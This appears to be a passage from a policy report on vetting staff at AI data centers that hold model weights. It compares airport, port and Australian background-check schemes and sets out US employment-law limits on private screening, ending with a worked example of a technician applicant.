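An operator could start this program almost immediately, using commercial searches and without new federal law. At the illustrative site, CIP-004 vetting might be enough for electricians and cooling mechanics whose badges open the plant rooms but not the server halls, provided no single one of them can shut down the whole site. Nuclear-plant vetting is the minimum for the 20 administrators, the technicians who handle drives and firmware, and the guards who decide whom to let in.

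## Airport badges and other schemes where the government runs part of the check

A nuclear plant does most of its own vetting, and the government supplies criminal records and a watchlist check. The government does more at US airports. The airport checks documents and criminal records and issues the badge, but the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the federal agency that screens passengers, makes its own assessment and can block anyone. An airport can therefore act on intelligence it never sees. However, each side can assume the other has checked more than it has, and a data-center program could have the same problem.

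### From the employer's request to the badge

The rules in Part 1542 of Title 49 (eCFR, *Airport Security*) cover anyone who needs unescorted access to an airport's secured areas, such as baggage handlers, caterers and mechanics. Many of them work for airlines or contractors, so the process usually begins when an employer asks the airport for a badge.

The airport checks two forms of identification, at least one government-issued and at least one with a photo. It also verifies the applicant's work history and right to work in the United States. The applicant then reads a list of disqualifying crimes, signs a form stating that none applies, and gives fingerprints while an airport employee or police officer watches. A deliberate lie on the form is a federal crime.

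TSA sends the fingerprints to the FBI and passes the results back to the airport, which compares them with the list. Meanwhile, TSA carries out a threat assessment, comparing the applicant's details with the terrorist watchlist and, if the applicant was born abroad, with immigration records. Analysts review possible watchlist matches by hand before TSA tells the airport whether to grant the badge.

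The last step before the badge is training under a TSA-approved curriculum. It covers where the holder may go, how to escort visitors, and how to challenge anyone who isn't wearing a badge.

| Step | Who decides | What a refused worker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and right to work | Airport | Part 1542 sets no appeal |
| Criminal record | Airport, using the federal list | Tell the airport within 30 days that the FBI record is wrong, then get it corrected |
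| Immigration status | TSA | Answer TSA's questions, then appeal to TSA |
| Terrorist watchlist | TSA | Part 1542 sets no appeal |

A worker can dispute an inaccurate conviction record but can't argue that an accurate one should not matter. A worker whom TSA refuses may be unable to read many of the requirements, because they are in a security directive that airports may share only with people who need it for their work.

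Investigators sometimes ask TSA not to block a suspect's badge, because losing it would reveal the investigation. The airport may then be employing someone the FBI is watching. A compute license should specify in advance whether investigators may make such a request about someone with access to model weights, since the theft of a copy can't be undone.

Airlines can run the criminal check on their own employees and certify the result. The airport may accept that certificate but may not demand a copy of the record. A data center should instead follow the rule for nuclear plants, which lets a plant inspect its contractors' vetting files.

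Airports must audit their badges at least once a year. If more are missing than the airport's security program allows, the airport must revalidate its badges or issue new ones. The U.S. *FAA Extension, Safety, and Security Act of 2016* requires TSA to notify Congress when more than 3 percent of these badges are missing at one of the largest airports, or more than 5 percent at any other. For the illustrative site's 160 privileged staff, 3 percent would be about five badges. A lost badge is less dangerous if the door also checks a fingerprint, so a data center with fingerprint checks could tolerate a few missing badges.

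### A fixed list of crimes or case-by-case judgment

The airport rule lists 28 types of disqualifying crime. Some, including murder, espionage and extortion, count in any form, while others, such as theft, fraud and bribery, count only as felonies. A conviction in the ten years before the application disqualifies the applicant, and a badge holder who is convicted of a listed crime must hand in the badge within 24 hours.

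Airports began fingerprinting all these workers after the September 11 attacks. The Federal Aviation Administration, which then regulated airport security, had concluded that its existing method of investigating people's employment was inadequate, according to its *Criminal History Records Checks* (2001).

Security clearance adjudicators and reviewing officials at nuclear plants weigh each case instead, so the two methods can lead to different decisions about the same person. The middle column below is based only on the federal minimum.

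| Applicant's history | Airport list | Case-by-case judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Felony fraud conviction nine years ago, money repaid, no trouble since | Refuse | Could approve |
| The same conviction 11 years ago | Approve | Could still count it |
| Charged with felony theft last month, no trial yet | Approve, then revoke if convicted | Could wait for the outcome |
| Fired last year for copying source code, never charged | Approve | Could refuse |

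The list is faster to apply than case-by-case judgment. A badging clerk can check a clean record against it in minutes, but may have to call a county court about an arrest with no recorded outcome. Under case-by-case judgment, a trained official must spend time on every file that contains anything unusual, and more time if the person asks for a review.

A list of disqualifying crimes also gives more consistent answers across sites than individual judgment, which depends on who reads the file. But two people who did the same thing can still get different results because state laws differ. Stealing a $1,500 laptop, for example, is a felony in some states and a misdemeanor in others.

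Each method is fairer in one way. Applicants can read the list before they apply, and a clerk has little room to reject someone out of dislike. But the list ignores what a person has done since the conviction. In the 2016 act, Congress told TSA to propose a 15-year lookback and to provide a waiver process that would consider the circumstances of the crime and any restitution. As of June 2026, Part 1542 still had the ten-year period and no waiver. The Transport Workers Union had opposed the longer period, and TWU (2016) argued that the list should include only crimes that reasonably make someone a security risk.

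For a data center, the omissions from the list of disqualifying crimes are the bigger problem. The list doesn't cover debts, foreign contacts or dishonesty that never reached a court. It includes the false marking of aircraft but not computer intrusion or export violations, so a compute regulator would have to write its own list.

Adjudicators who use judgment can catch more of these problems, but they can also excuse too much. An inspector general's audit of the port worker credential, DHS OIG (2016), found that TSA's adjudicators could approve applicants despite questionable circumstances.

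A data center could combine the methods by using a short list of serious crimes, with a waiver, to settle the clearest cases quickly and having a reviewing official judge the rest. The list alone, like the power grid's lighter check, would be enough only for lower-risk jobs.

### The 73 workers TSA did not flag

In June 2015, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general published an audit, *TSA Can Improve Aviation Worker Vetting*. The auditors had asked the National Counterterrorism Center to check more than 900,000 active airport workers against its classified database of people linked to terrorism. The check turned up 73 workers with terrorism-related codes whom TSA had not identified. They worked for major airlines, airport vendors and other employers.

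TSA missed these 73 people because interagency policy limited the categories of record it could receive, and their codes were not in its copy of the watchlist. Its matching software was not the cause. Some of the codes existed only in the classified database, which holds records that don't meet the watchlist's criteria.

The Los Angeles Times' *73 airport workers with possible terrorism ties passed TSA background checks* (2015) quotes the inspector general, John Roth, describing "possible terrorism-related information", which does not establish that the 73 were terrorists. They were only about one in 12,000 of the workers in the comparison. According to the audit, the terrorism check was generally effective because TSA rechecked every badge holder each time the watchlist changed. TSA had told airports to refuse or revoke 58 badges since 2003.

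The auditors were more critical of the checks TSA left to airports. TSA had questioned the immigration status of nearly 29,000 applicants since 2004 and refused more than 4,800 of them, although airports had already approved all of the applicants it questioned to work. Some may simply have lacked the right papers, but the number suggests airports were not checking carefully.

TSA had little ability to check how well airports vetted applicants. At larger airports, its yearly inspections covered as few as 1 percent of applications, and inspectors generally saw photocopies, which can hide signs of forgery. Airports rarely kept electronic records of their decisions about applicants' criminal histories, so TSA couldn't systematically check whether they had applied the list correctly.

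Incomplete records from the airports also weakened TSA's own search. Nearly 87,000 active workers had no Social Security number on file, which made watchlist matches harder to confirm. TSA could not legally require the number. Another 1,500 records had first names of one or two letters. Some may have been real names, but initials are of little use when searching by name.

TSA accepted all six of the audit's recommendations and said it would ask for the missing categories by the end of 2015. Roth (2016) repeated the main findings to Congress the following February. The 2016 act then gave TSA and the Director of National Intelligence 30 days to arrange automatic access to more of the classified database. It is unclear how many of the missing categories TSA now receives.

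The act also required TSA to issue guidance on making a noncitizen's airport badge expire no later than their work permission. It gave airports direct access to federal systems for checking immigration status and work eligibility, and it required TSA and the FBI to extend Rap Back, the FBI's arrest-alert service, to airport workers.

Even a complete terrorist watchlist would not cover foreign intelligence services, which are also the main gap in the nuclear program. A law creating a government check for data-center staff should therefore name the databases the check covers. It should also provide for the kind of test the auditors ran, in which someone with wider access searches the same names and counts what the routine check missed.

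### Problems reported in 2025 and 2026

The coordination problems have continued. In July 2026, TSA told airports that more badges were being activated before it had finished vetting the holders, according to an airport trade group's notes, AAAE's *Summary of TSA's July Conference Call for Airport Stakeholders* (2026). TSA had also found that several airports lost current badge holders' records when they changed badging software. This left gaps in TSA's vetting, which airports generally noticed only when someone came to renew a badge. The notes don't give the number of people affected.

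A data center could prevent both errors fairly easily. Its badge system could require an approval code from the government before activating a badge, and the two sides could compare their lists every week, which would take a few minutes for 160 names.

TSA has been slower to fix the data problems that the 2015 audit raised. It did not propose new consent wording that would let it verify applicants' Social Security numbers with the Social Security Administration until December 2025, according to AAAE's *TSA Issues Two Proposed National Amendments for Notice and Comment* (2025). A companion proposal would extend the rules for badging staff to airlines that issue their own badges. In August 2026, TSA expected to finish both around October, according to AAAE's *Summary of TSA's August Conference Call for Airport Stakeholders* (2026).

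The proposals are part of a larger change. AAAE's *Summary of TSA's June Conference Call for Airport Stakeholders* (2026) says TSA intends to break up the restricted directive on threat assessments and move its contents into airports' security programs, which airports can comment on before changes take effect.

In 2023, TSA amended airports' security programs to require the airports to physically screen their workers. In August 2025, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, told TSA to use formal rulemaking instead. A compute regulator that tried to tighten vetting through private instructions to operators could face the same legal challenge.

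There is little newer evidence on how well airport vetting works. An August 2025 inspector general's report criticized poor coordination on insider threats, but it concerned TSA's own employees (Bloomberg Government's *TSA Faulted for Fumbling Coordination on Insider Threat Risks* (2025)). TSA does not appear to publish regular figures on how many airport workers it vets or how long they wait, so a data-center operator can't use the airport system to plan its hiring.

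### Ports, chemical plants and Australia

Three other programs divide the work differently.

| Program | What the government does | What the operator does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port worker credential (TWIC) | Makes all the checks, decides and issues the card | Checks the card and controls entry | Running |
| Chemical-facility check | Searched the terrorist watchlist | Checked identity, criminal record and right to work | Authority lapsed in July 2023 |
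| AusCheck (Australia) | Checks criminal record, security risk and right to work | Names the workers to check and acts on the results | Running |

The Transportation Worker Identification Credential, or TWIC, is a biometric card for people who need unescorted access to secure areas of ports and ships. About 2.3 million people held one in December 2025, according to GAO's *Transportation Worker Identification Credential* (2026). The card is generally valid for five years, and TSA keeps checking its holders during that time. A refused applicant can appeal or ask for a waiver.

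Workers need only one card for all ports, an arrangement that would suit engineers who travel between data centers. The weak point is checking cards at the gate. When TSA cancels a card, it adds the number to a public list, but only terminals for large passenger ships, chiefly cruise terminals, have to check that list. Other high-risk sites don't have to install card readers until 2029. GAO heard of one worker whose card had been canceled and who used his father's at a site with no reader.

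TSA offers a free phone app that scans a card and checks it against the list of canceled cards. GAO interviewed members of ten port security committees, and none reported using it. Even the Coast Guard, which inspects the ports, was checking cards by eye in May 2026 because it had no readers that worked with the list. A data-center rule should require every door and login system to receive cancellations automatically.

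The chemical-facility check was closer to the airport model. Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, high-risk plants did the ordinary background checks themselves, and the government checked names against the terrorist watchlist. When Congress let the program's authority expire in July 2023, the government could no longer require or run those searches. Plants could still check court records, but they could not buy a replacement for the watchlist from a private firm. Congress had not revived the program by early 2025, though that may have changed. A compute license that depends on a government search needs either permanent legal authority for the search or a rule for what operators do if it stops.

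Australia's scheme is the only one of the three that names data facilities. Operators of certain critical infrastructure must have a risk management program that identifies their critical workers. *Critical Infrastructure Risk Management Program (CIRMP)*, from the government background-checking service AusCheck, says these can include contractors and anyone who controls critical components or has unescorted access to them. The operator may then use AusCheck to vet these workers.

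An AusCheck background check covers identity, criminal record and, for noncitizens, the right to work, according to Industrial Cyber's *AusCheck launches new background checking portal for critical infrastructure operators*. It also includes a security assessment by the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation, the domestic intelligence agency. This assessment makes the check more relevant to espionage than a search of a terrorist watchlist.

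The Australian operator also has more say in the decision than a US airport does. Its program must set out how it will manage a worker who gets an adverse security assessment, whereas TSA tells the airport to refuse the badge. The operator can therefore consider what the job involves, but it could also keep an engineer who is hard to replace and whom the intelligence agency distrusts. For people who can copy model weights, a binding refusal seems safer.

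AusCheck advises people to apply at least six weeks before they need access, but says in *Apply for a critical infrastructure background check* that it processes most applications sooner. A six-week wait would leave about two of the illustrative site's 100 technical posts empty on average. A company may first need up to six months to join the service.

The check appears to be optional for data centers. AusCheck's *About the Critical Infrastructure Risk Management Program (CIRMP)* lists data storage or processing among the sectors that may use it. Rules made in June 2026 require some operators' critical workers to have an AusCheck check or a security clearance if they can access critical components. Those rules affect nine types of infrastructure, according to *Australia's Enhanced CIRMP Rules* (Wong, Steenkamp and colleagues, 2026). The government's Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre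 (CISC) lists the nine types originally proposed, which do not include data storage or processing.

The Federal Register of Legislation's *Security of Critical Infrastructure Legislation Amendment (Enhanced Critical Infrastructure Risk Management Program)* (2026) lists the June rules as no longer in force after September 7. The requirement may well continue, though, because Australian amending rules normally expire once they have changed the main rules. AusCheck still describes the requirement as current.

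Some AI sites may also fall outside the scheme. Australian law defines a critical data storage or processing asset mainly by whether it serves governments or other critical infrastructure. A cloud provider with government customers could qualify, while a site where a company only trains its own models might not.

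## Employment-law limits on private background screening

Until a law or a license requires vetting, a US data-center operator can screen its staff only as far as employment law allows for any private company. The law still permits a lot of screening. In a joint guide, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job-discrimination law, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) say that employers may generally ask about a person's background or require a check, with limits on medical and genetic questions. An operator could ask every applicant about ten years of jobs, outside income and payments from foreign governments.

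The law is stricter about how the operator checks the answers and what it does with them. Using a screening firm's report triggers legal duties that a phone call by the operator's own staff does not. The rules also vary by state, and California law may protect an administrator who works from home in California for a site in Texas.

### The Fair Credit Reporting Act, step by step

The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when an employer buys a report from a company that compiles background information. Despite its name, it covers court records and job histories as well as credit. The FTC, which enforces the act, describes these steps for employers:

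1. The operator tells the applicant in writing that it may use a background report. This notice must be a separate document, not a paragraph in the application form.
2. The applicant gives written permission. It can also cover later reports if the form makes that clear, so an operator that plans regular rechecks should ask for it at the start.
3. The operator certifies to the screening firm that it has done both and will not use the report to discriminate.
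4. The firm sends the report.
5. If the operator is thinking of refusing the applicant because of the report, it first sends them a copy and a summary of their rights.
6. The operator gives the applicant time to reply.
7. If it still refuses them, it sends a final notice that names the firm and explains that the firm did not make the decision. The notice must also tell the applicant how to dispute errors and get another free copy within 60 days.

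The act sets no length for the wait in step 6. A lawyers' checklist, Product Law Perspective's *Before Obtaining a Consumer Report*, gives at least five business days. The wait gives an applicant time to correct an error in the report, such as a theft conviction that belongs to another person with the same name, before the job goes to someone else.

Federal law generally stops screening firms from reporting arrests, lawsuits and unpaid debts that are more than seven years old, though it sets no limit for convictions. These limits don't apply to jobs that pay $75,000 a year or more, which would include most administrators and many technicians. If the firm interviews people about the applicant's character, the operator must tell the applicant and, if asked, describe the scope of the inquiry.

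The act excludes investigations of suspected misconduct, or of compliance with the law or the employer's existing policies. *FTC Closes Investigation Against Health Care Provider* (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, September 2015) reports that FTC staff, in a letter to a health company, rejected applying this exclusion to job applicants. The staff argued that it covers only current employees and would otherwise leave little of the rule in force. On that reading, a licensed operator could not skip the notices to applicants by calling its vetting a compliance investigation. A staff letter does not bind a court, but an operator would be unwise to design its hiring around the opposite view.

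Another exception lets a federal agency delay giving someone a copy of the report during a national-security investigation. The agency must first find in writing that disclosure would cause a listed harm, such as exposing classified information. When the investigation ends, the agency must hand over the report, with classified material redacted. The U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports* defines these investigations to include only government inquiries into access to classified information or its loss. A private operator cannot use the exception, and an agency probably could not use it for data-center staff who don't need access to classified information.

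### California's stricter rules for outside reports

Just Security singles out California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) because most frontier labs are headquartered in the state. ICRAA covers reports on a person's character, reputation or way of life that a screening firm compiles "through any means" (Public.law, *Civil Code section 1786.2*). It covered only information from interviews until the legislature removed that limit in 1998, and it now applies to an ordinary court-record search by a screening firm.

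| | Federal act | ICRAA |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets a copy of the report | Anyone the employer may refuse because of it | Anyone who ticks a box asking for it, within three business days |
| Old convictions | No limit | Seven years from disposition, release or parole |
| Arrests that did not lead to a conviction | Usually up to seven years | Not reportable |
| Minimum damages | $100, for willful violations | $10,000, except in class actions |

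The written disclosure must also name the screening firm and describe the nature and scope of the investigation, according to the statute's text on FindLaw. An operator should not put all the disclosures on one form, because a federal appeals court held in 2019 that adding state disclosures to the federal notice violates the federal rule that the notice must stand alone.

The time limit on convictions has led to litigation. Proskauer's *Kemp v. Superior Court, 86 Cal. App. 5th 981 (2022)* (2023) describes a man who lost a job offer in 2020 after a screening firm reported his 2011 conviction. Federal law allowed the report, but ICRAA did not, so he sued the firm. The limit doesn't apply if a government regulator explicitly requires the employer to check for older records, according to the text at Counsel Stack.

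ICRAA also limits what a firm may repeat from interviews. For example, a firm can't report a neighbor's claim that an applicant regularly meets foreign officials unless it has tried to confirm the claim with another source who has direct knowledge, or the neighbor is the best possible source. This rule is sensible for counterintelligence checks, where gossip could end someone's career.

Mistakes in the forms can be expensive. The $10,000 figure comes from Justia's *2007 California Civil Code Article 4. Remedies* (2007). If an operator used a defective form for the illustrative site's 160 privileged staff and each of them sued separately, the minimum would be $1.6 million plus legal fees. About 1,200 people brought similar claims in the cases behind the Supreme Court of California's *Connor v. First Student, Inc* (2018). The lead plaintiff, a school bus driver, received her disclosure in a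 "Safety Packet". Ticking the box to get her report would also have released the company from legal claims over the check. The court let her case proceed and held that an employer must follow both ICRAA and California's separate credit-report law when a report falls under both.

An operator that runs its own background checks has more freedom, because Public.law's *Civil Code section 1786.55* leaves most in-house reference and background checks outside ICRAA. Public records are an exception. Under Public.law's *Civil Code section 1786.53*, an employer that looks up a person's conviction or lawsuit must give them a copy of the record within seven days, unless they have waived that right. The waiver has no effect if the employer then rejects the person because of the record.

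Farella Braun + Martel's *Are You Background Checking Your Contractors?* reports that no appellate court had decided whether independent contractors have the same rights as employees, but that California courts seemed inclined to protect them. The law firm advises treating them like employees. This adds little work for a data center, since the forms are the same.

### When an operator may ask about convictions

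Fair-chance laws, often called "ban the box" laws, delay questions about criminal history until the employer has seen the rest of the application. California's Fair Chance Act applies to private employers with five or more employees. It also covers existing employees who are up for promotion or undergoing a background check, according to the state fact sheet in Knowledge Services' *CA Fair Chance Act (Ban the Box)*.

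A California operator can't ask about convictions until it has made a conditional job offer. Even if an applicant volunteers the information earlier, the operator must ignore it until it has decided whether to make the offer (Payne & Fears, 2023). An operator that wants every applicant to complete an SF-86-style form would therefore have to remove the criminal-history questions and ask them after the conditional offer.

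Before withdrawing the offer, the operator must assess the individual case. The California Civil Rights Department's *Additional Modifications to Text of Proposed Modifications to Employment Regulations* (2023), a draft of the state's rules, requires a "direct and adverse relationship" between the conviction and the specific duties of the job. The operator then sends the applicant a preliminary decision with a copy of the report. The applicant has at least five business days to reply, and five more if they dispute the record and are gathering evidence. If the operator confirms its decision, it must tell the applicant in writing that they can complain to the state.

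*California 2017 AB1008 Enrolled* (LegiScan, 2017) exempts jobs for which a law requires "an employer or agent thereof" to check criminal history. Payne & Fears explain that it isn't enough for the law to require some other body to run the check. The operator might therefore not qualify for the exemption under a split scheme, where a license condition has a federal agency search criminal records while the operator only waits for the answer. The condition should require the operator to obtain the check, even if a government office carries it out.

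Local rules can go further. Los Angeles County has had an ordinance for its unincorporated areas since September 2024, and Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) describes several of its requirements as well beyond those of other laws. A separate federal law delays criminal-history questions for work on federal contracts, except for work involving classified access or national-security duties. Some states have no fair-chance law for private employers.

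### Debts, social media and cannabis

About a dozen states restrict employers' use of credit reports. California allows them only for listed kinds of job, including jobs with access to proprietary or confidential information, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023). That exception should cover anyone who can reach model weights, but the case is weaker for a cooling mechanic whose badge opens only the pump room. According to the 2025 edition, the operator must name the exception it relies on in its notice to the applicant, so it has to decide whether one applies before ordering the report.

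California and many other states also bar employers from demanding the password to an applicant's personal social-media account. California employers also can't require the applicant to log in while an interviewer watches. They can read public posts, though a screening firm that compiles those posts produces a report under the federal act. Public profiles may reveal an undisclosed second job, but also religion, health and family background, which the operator must not use. The operator would be safer if someone outside the hiring decision read the posts and passed on only what bears on security.

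Federal law gives employers considerable freedom to test for illegal drugs. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) does not treat these tests as medical examinations, though it does treat alcohol tests that way. State cannabis laws are stricter. Since 2024, California has barred most employers from penalizing someone for using cannabis away from work, or for a test that detects only the inactive traces it leaves in the body for weeks. Employers can still use tests that detect the active ingredient or measure impairment, and they can forbid use at work. New York bars most cannabis testing unless a law requires it.

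California exempts jobs that require a federal background investigation or clearance. Its law also does not override federal drug-testing requirements, including those attached to "federal licensing-related benefits". A compute license that required drug tests would probably fit that wording.

Random testing raises a further problem in California, because the privacy right in the state's constitution applies to private companies as well as the government. Courts have generally been more willing to accept random tests where an impaired worker could seriously hurt someone, which is another reason to limit them to armed guards and high-voltage workers.

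### Polygraphs and psychological tests

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from asking staff or applicants to take a lie-detector test. They can't punish anyone for refusing one. Four of its exemptions could matter to a data center:

- Federal, state and local governments may test their own employees.
- The federal government may test some contractors' staff for intelligence or counterintelligence purposes, mainly in defense, nuclear-weapons and intelligence work.
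- A security company may test applicants for guard jobs at facilities with a significant impact on national security or on public health or safety.
- An employer investigating a specific loss, such as a theft, may ask an employee to take a polygraph if the employee had access and the employer has a reasonable suspicion. It can't fire them on the result alone.

The guard exemption in the federal polygraph act applies only to companies whose main business is security. A contract guard firm might therefore be able to polygraph applicants for posts at an AI data center, while the operator could not test guards it hired itself. The act also leaves stricter state laws in place, and California bars private employers from requiring a polygraph as a condition of a job.

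An operator loses little by doing without polygraphs. In a 2003 study, the National Research Council considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that included ten spies. A polygraph set to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. The council concluded that the test was too inaccurate for agencies to rely on when screening employees.

The ADA limits when an employer can give psychological tests that count as medical examinations. The employer can't give one before making a job offer. After the offer, it may do so if everyone entering the same kind of job takes the same examination. If the results lead it to reject someone because of a disability, it must show that its standard is job-related and necessary for the business. For existing employees, the examination itself must be job-related and necessary for the business. An operator that introduces assessments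 at a running site will therefore find it harder to test current staff than new hires.

Some personality questionnaires count as medical examinations. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a federal appeals court ruled against a rental chain that had used parts of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory to choose managers. The court held that the test was designed partly to reveal mental illness, rejecting the company's argument that it was measuring only personality traits. A questionnaire that measures only honesty or work habits usually does not count as a medical examination, though Massachusetts treats written honesty tests as lie detectors.

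Nuclear plants can require psychological assessments because federal regulations mandate them, and the ADA's rules accept compliance with another federal requirement as a defense. A data center without such a mandate would do better to limit the assessment to new hires in the few jobs where one person could copy the model weights.

### Discrimination claims and the federal retreat

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bars job discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It also bars practices that have a disparate impact, which means they screen out one group more than others, even unintentionally, without a good enough business reason. Because conviction rates differ by race, a ban on anyone with a criminal record can lead to a disparate-impact claim. The EEOC has long told employers to consider the seriousness of the offense, the time since the conviction or sentence,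 and the nature of the job, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (1994), a guide last revised in 2019.

The federal government has largely stopped bringing disparate-impact cases. In Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, President Trump directed the EEOC to remove disparate-impact claims from its enforcement work, including by dismissing lawsuits, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The agency's enforcement plan for 2025–2029 instead prioritizes intentional discrimination, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission*.

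The government went further in June 2026, when the Department of Justice announced a legal opinion in *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*. Under the opinion, employers can use practices generally related to job performance, including criminal-background checks, if the practices are reasonable or useful, or serve a valid business purpose. The opinion also requires anyone who challenges a practice to show that it caused the unequal result and to identify an equally effective alternative.

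Rejecting everyone with a record remains legally risky for operators. The opinion guides federal agencies, but it does not bind the courts or repeal the statute, so applicants can still sue. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former agency leaders consider the opinion a risk to employers. A later administration could also resume enforcement. California's draft rules separately forbid using conviction history in a way that has an unjustified adverse impact on a protected group. A short list of relevant crimes with individual review is much easier to defend than a general ban, and it excludes fewer good applicants.

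Title VII's national-security exception lets an employer refuse to employ someone who has not met a security requirement for the job, if the requirement comes from a program under a federal statute or executive order. The exception covers a denied clearance but not a company's own security policy, however serious the threat. It would probably cover a license condition if Congress had authorized the program, but the operator would have to apply the condition to everyone in the job. The exception is not a defense under the ADA or state law, and separate rules on citizenship and national origin limit how an operator treats foreign nationals.

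### *NASA v. Nelson* and the constitutional question

The US Constitution restrains the government rather than private employers, so it applies to background checks only when the government runs or orders them. The leading case, *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), concerned contractor staff at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs for NASA. After the government extended its standard background checks to contractors, 28 employees sued. None held a job that NASA classed as sensitive, and some had worked there for decades.

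In NASA v. Nelson, contract employees objected to a question about recent treatment or counseling for illegal drug use, and to a form that asked references for any reason to question the employee's honesty and for other adverse information. A lower court had blocked both. The Supreme Court sided with NASA without dissent. It assumed, without deciding, that the Constitution protects some right to privacy in personal information, then found the questions reasonable and noted that the Privacy Act limited disclosure of the answers. Justices Scalia and Thomas would have held that no such right exists.

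The decision makes a constitutional challenge to mandatory data-center vetting look weak, since the stakes are higher for someone who can copy model weights than they were for most of the laboratory's staff. But the Court relied partly on the government's role as an employer and manager of its own operations. A compute regulator would be ordering checks on a private company's staff at a private site, and a court might examine broad questions more closely. Narrow questions and strict limits on sharing the answers would help the regulator defend the rule.

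### Whether candidates should see counterintelligence findings

ICRAA's right to a copy is now the main target of people who want stronger private vetting. Lyons (2026), in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, asked Congress to let companies, particularly technology companies, check employees for foreign ownership, control or influence, and to override state laws that stand in the way. Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer, co-founded the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage. He pointed out that a company may have no way to know that a new employee draws a second salary from a program linked to the Chinese military.

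He objects to ICRAA because "a counterintelligence assessment is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate." The worry is reasonable, since a candidate working for a foreign service could learn from the report which of their contacts the investigator had found, and the service could then give its next recruit a better cover story.

ICRAA is a smaller obstacle than the testimony suggests. A screening firm does not have to reveal its private sources outside a lawsuit, according to Public.law's *Civil Code section 1786.10*. An operator with its own counterintelligence staff can do most of its screening in-house, where its main ICRAA duty is to hand over public records. An employer that suspects a particular person of wrongdoing can commission a report without the usual disclosure and copy. Lyons describes several thefts in detail, including one by a Google engineer convicted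 of taking chip designs, but no case in which ICRAA stopped a check that would have caught the thief.

Overriding ICRAA would also solve only part of the problem. The federal act would still require the operator to give applicants a copy of an outside report before rejecting them because of it. California's general privacy law, which has covered job applicants since 2023, may also let them request much of an in-house file. If Congress wants operators to keep an assessment secret, it will have to amend the federal act and deal with more than one state law.

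The Just Security article proposes a narrower override than Lyons does. It would remove the procedural requirements of ICRAA and similar laws only for defined sensitive AI roles, and leave the laws' other protections in place. At the illustrative site, the override might cover the 20 administrators and perhaps some technicians, but not the planners. The article also suggests that the government keep the sensitive findings, which would reduce the need for any override.

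The case for disclosure is strongest where the findings are most likely to be wrong. In *Connor*, the California court explained that people need to know they have a right to a copy of the report so that they can correct errors and ask for a new investigation. Foreign-influence checks depend heavily on matching names across languages, and many people share the same name once it is written in the Latin alphabet. If a screening firm confuses an engineer with a military researcher, the engineer could lose one job after another without learning why. The operator would also lose a good engineer by mistaking them for a spy.

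A compromise could follow the federal act's exception for government agencies. The operator would always show the candidate the factual claims that led to a refusal, such as a job, a payment or a company directorship. It could withhold the analysis and the sources, and give the full file to an independent reviewer who could reopen the case. A foreign agent would still learn something from the facts, but for most refusals that seems worth accepting to catch mistaken identity. The government can handle the rare case where even the facts are secret.

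### What a license condition would change

A federal license condition would make some checks easier and leave others almost unchanged. The table uses California as its example of a strict state.

| Check | Operator acting on its own | If the condition requires it | State rules left unless Congress overrides them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside background report | Notice, consent and a copy before refusal | Same federal steps | ICRAA's disclosure and copy |
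| Convictions | After a conditional offer, up to seven years back | Can ask earlier, and look further back if the condition explicitly says so | Duty to supply copies, and any fair-chance law without a suitable exemption |
| Credit history | Listed jobs only | Any job for which the condition requires it | Notice rules and the ban on reporting medical debt |
| Personal social media | Public posts | Little change | Ban on demanding access to accounts |
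| Cannabis test | Only tests that ignore inactive traces | The test the condition specifies | Laws in states that don't exempt federal requirements |
| Psychological examination | New hires after an offer, existing staff only if job-related and necessary | Easier to justify for both | State disability and privacy law |
| Polygraph | Almost never | No change, unless Congress adds an exemption | State polygraph bans |

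Several of these answers would depend on how the condition is worded. A requirement to "screen staff appropriately" would not lift the seven-year limit on convictions, because ICRAA's exception applies only when there is an explicit requirement to look for older records. The regulator should state the lookback period and name the jobs covered. It should also put the requirement in a published regulation, since an operator that relied on a private letter or a voluntary agreement might struggle to show that the law required the check.

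A valid federal rule overrides a state law when a company cannot obey both. Most of the rules in the last column only add a form, a copy or a short wait. The operator can obey those and still comply with its license, so they would probably still apply unless Congress clearly said otherwise.

### A technician with a theft conviction and heavy debts

Suppose a man applies for a job as a hardware technician at a California site, where he would replace drives that hold model weights. He was convicted of theft six years ago, has served his sentence, and owes $80,000. No license condition applies, and the operator uses an outside screening firm.

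The operator first interviews the candidate without mentioning criminal history and makes a conditional offer. It then sends the federal notice, the ICRAA disclosure and the credit-report notice, which cites the candidate's access to confidential information. The candidate signs the consent forms and ticks the box to request a copy.

The firm can report the conviction because it is less than seven years old. If he had applied 18 months later, the conviction might have been too old to report, depending on when he left prison or parole. The firm can't include medical debt, so if he owes $50,000 of the total directly to hospitals, the operator will see only the other $30,000.

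The operator must decide whether an applicant's theft conviction relates directly to the job. If he stole laptops from a former employer's stockroom, it clearly does, since he would again be handling valuable equipment with little supervision. A shoplifting conviction from his student days would be a much weaker reason to reject him. His work since then also matters, and five years of handling customers' drives without a complaint is better evidence of how he would do this job than the conviction.

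Fair-chance law doesn't cover a technician's debts, but the operator should still ask how the debts arose and whether the technician is paying them down. It should apply the same standard to every technician, partly because an inconsistent standard would risk a discrimination claim.

If the operator decides to refuse the applicant, it sends him a preliminary notice with the report and waits. Assuming the report takes five business days and the operator drafts the notice the next day, the process takes about 11 business days from the offer, or 16 if he disputes the record and needs time to gather evidence. Both fit within a 30-day vetting target. If the file supports the decision, the operator can lawfully refuse him. It could instead offer him work on cooling equipment or on servers from which someone else has removed the drives.

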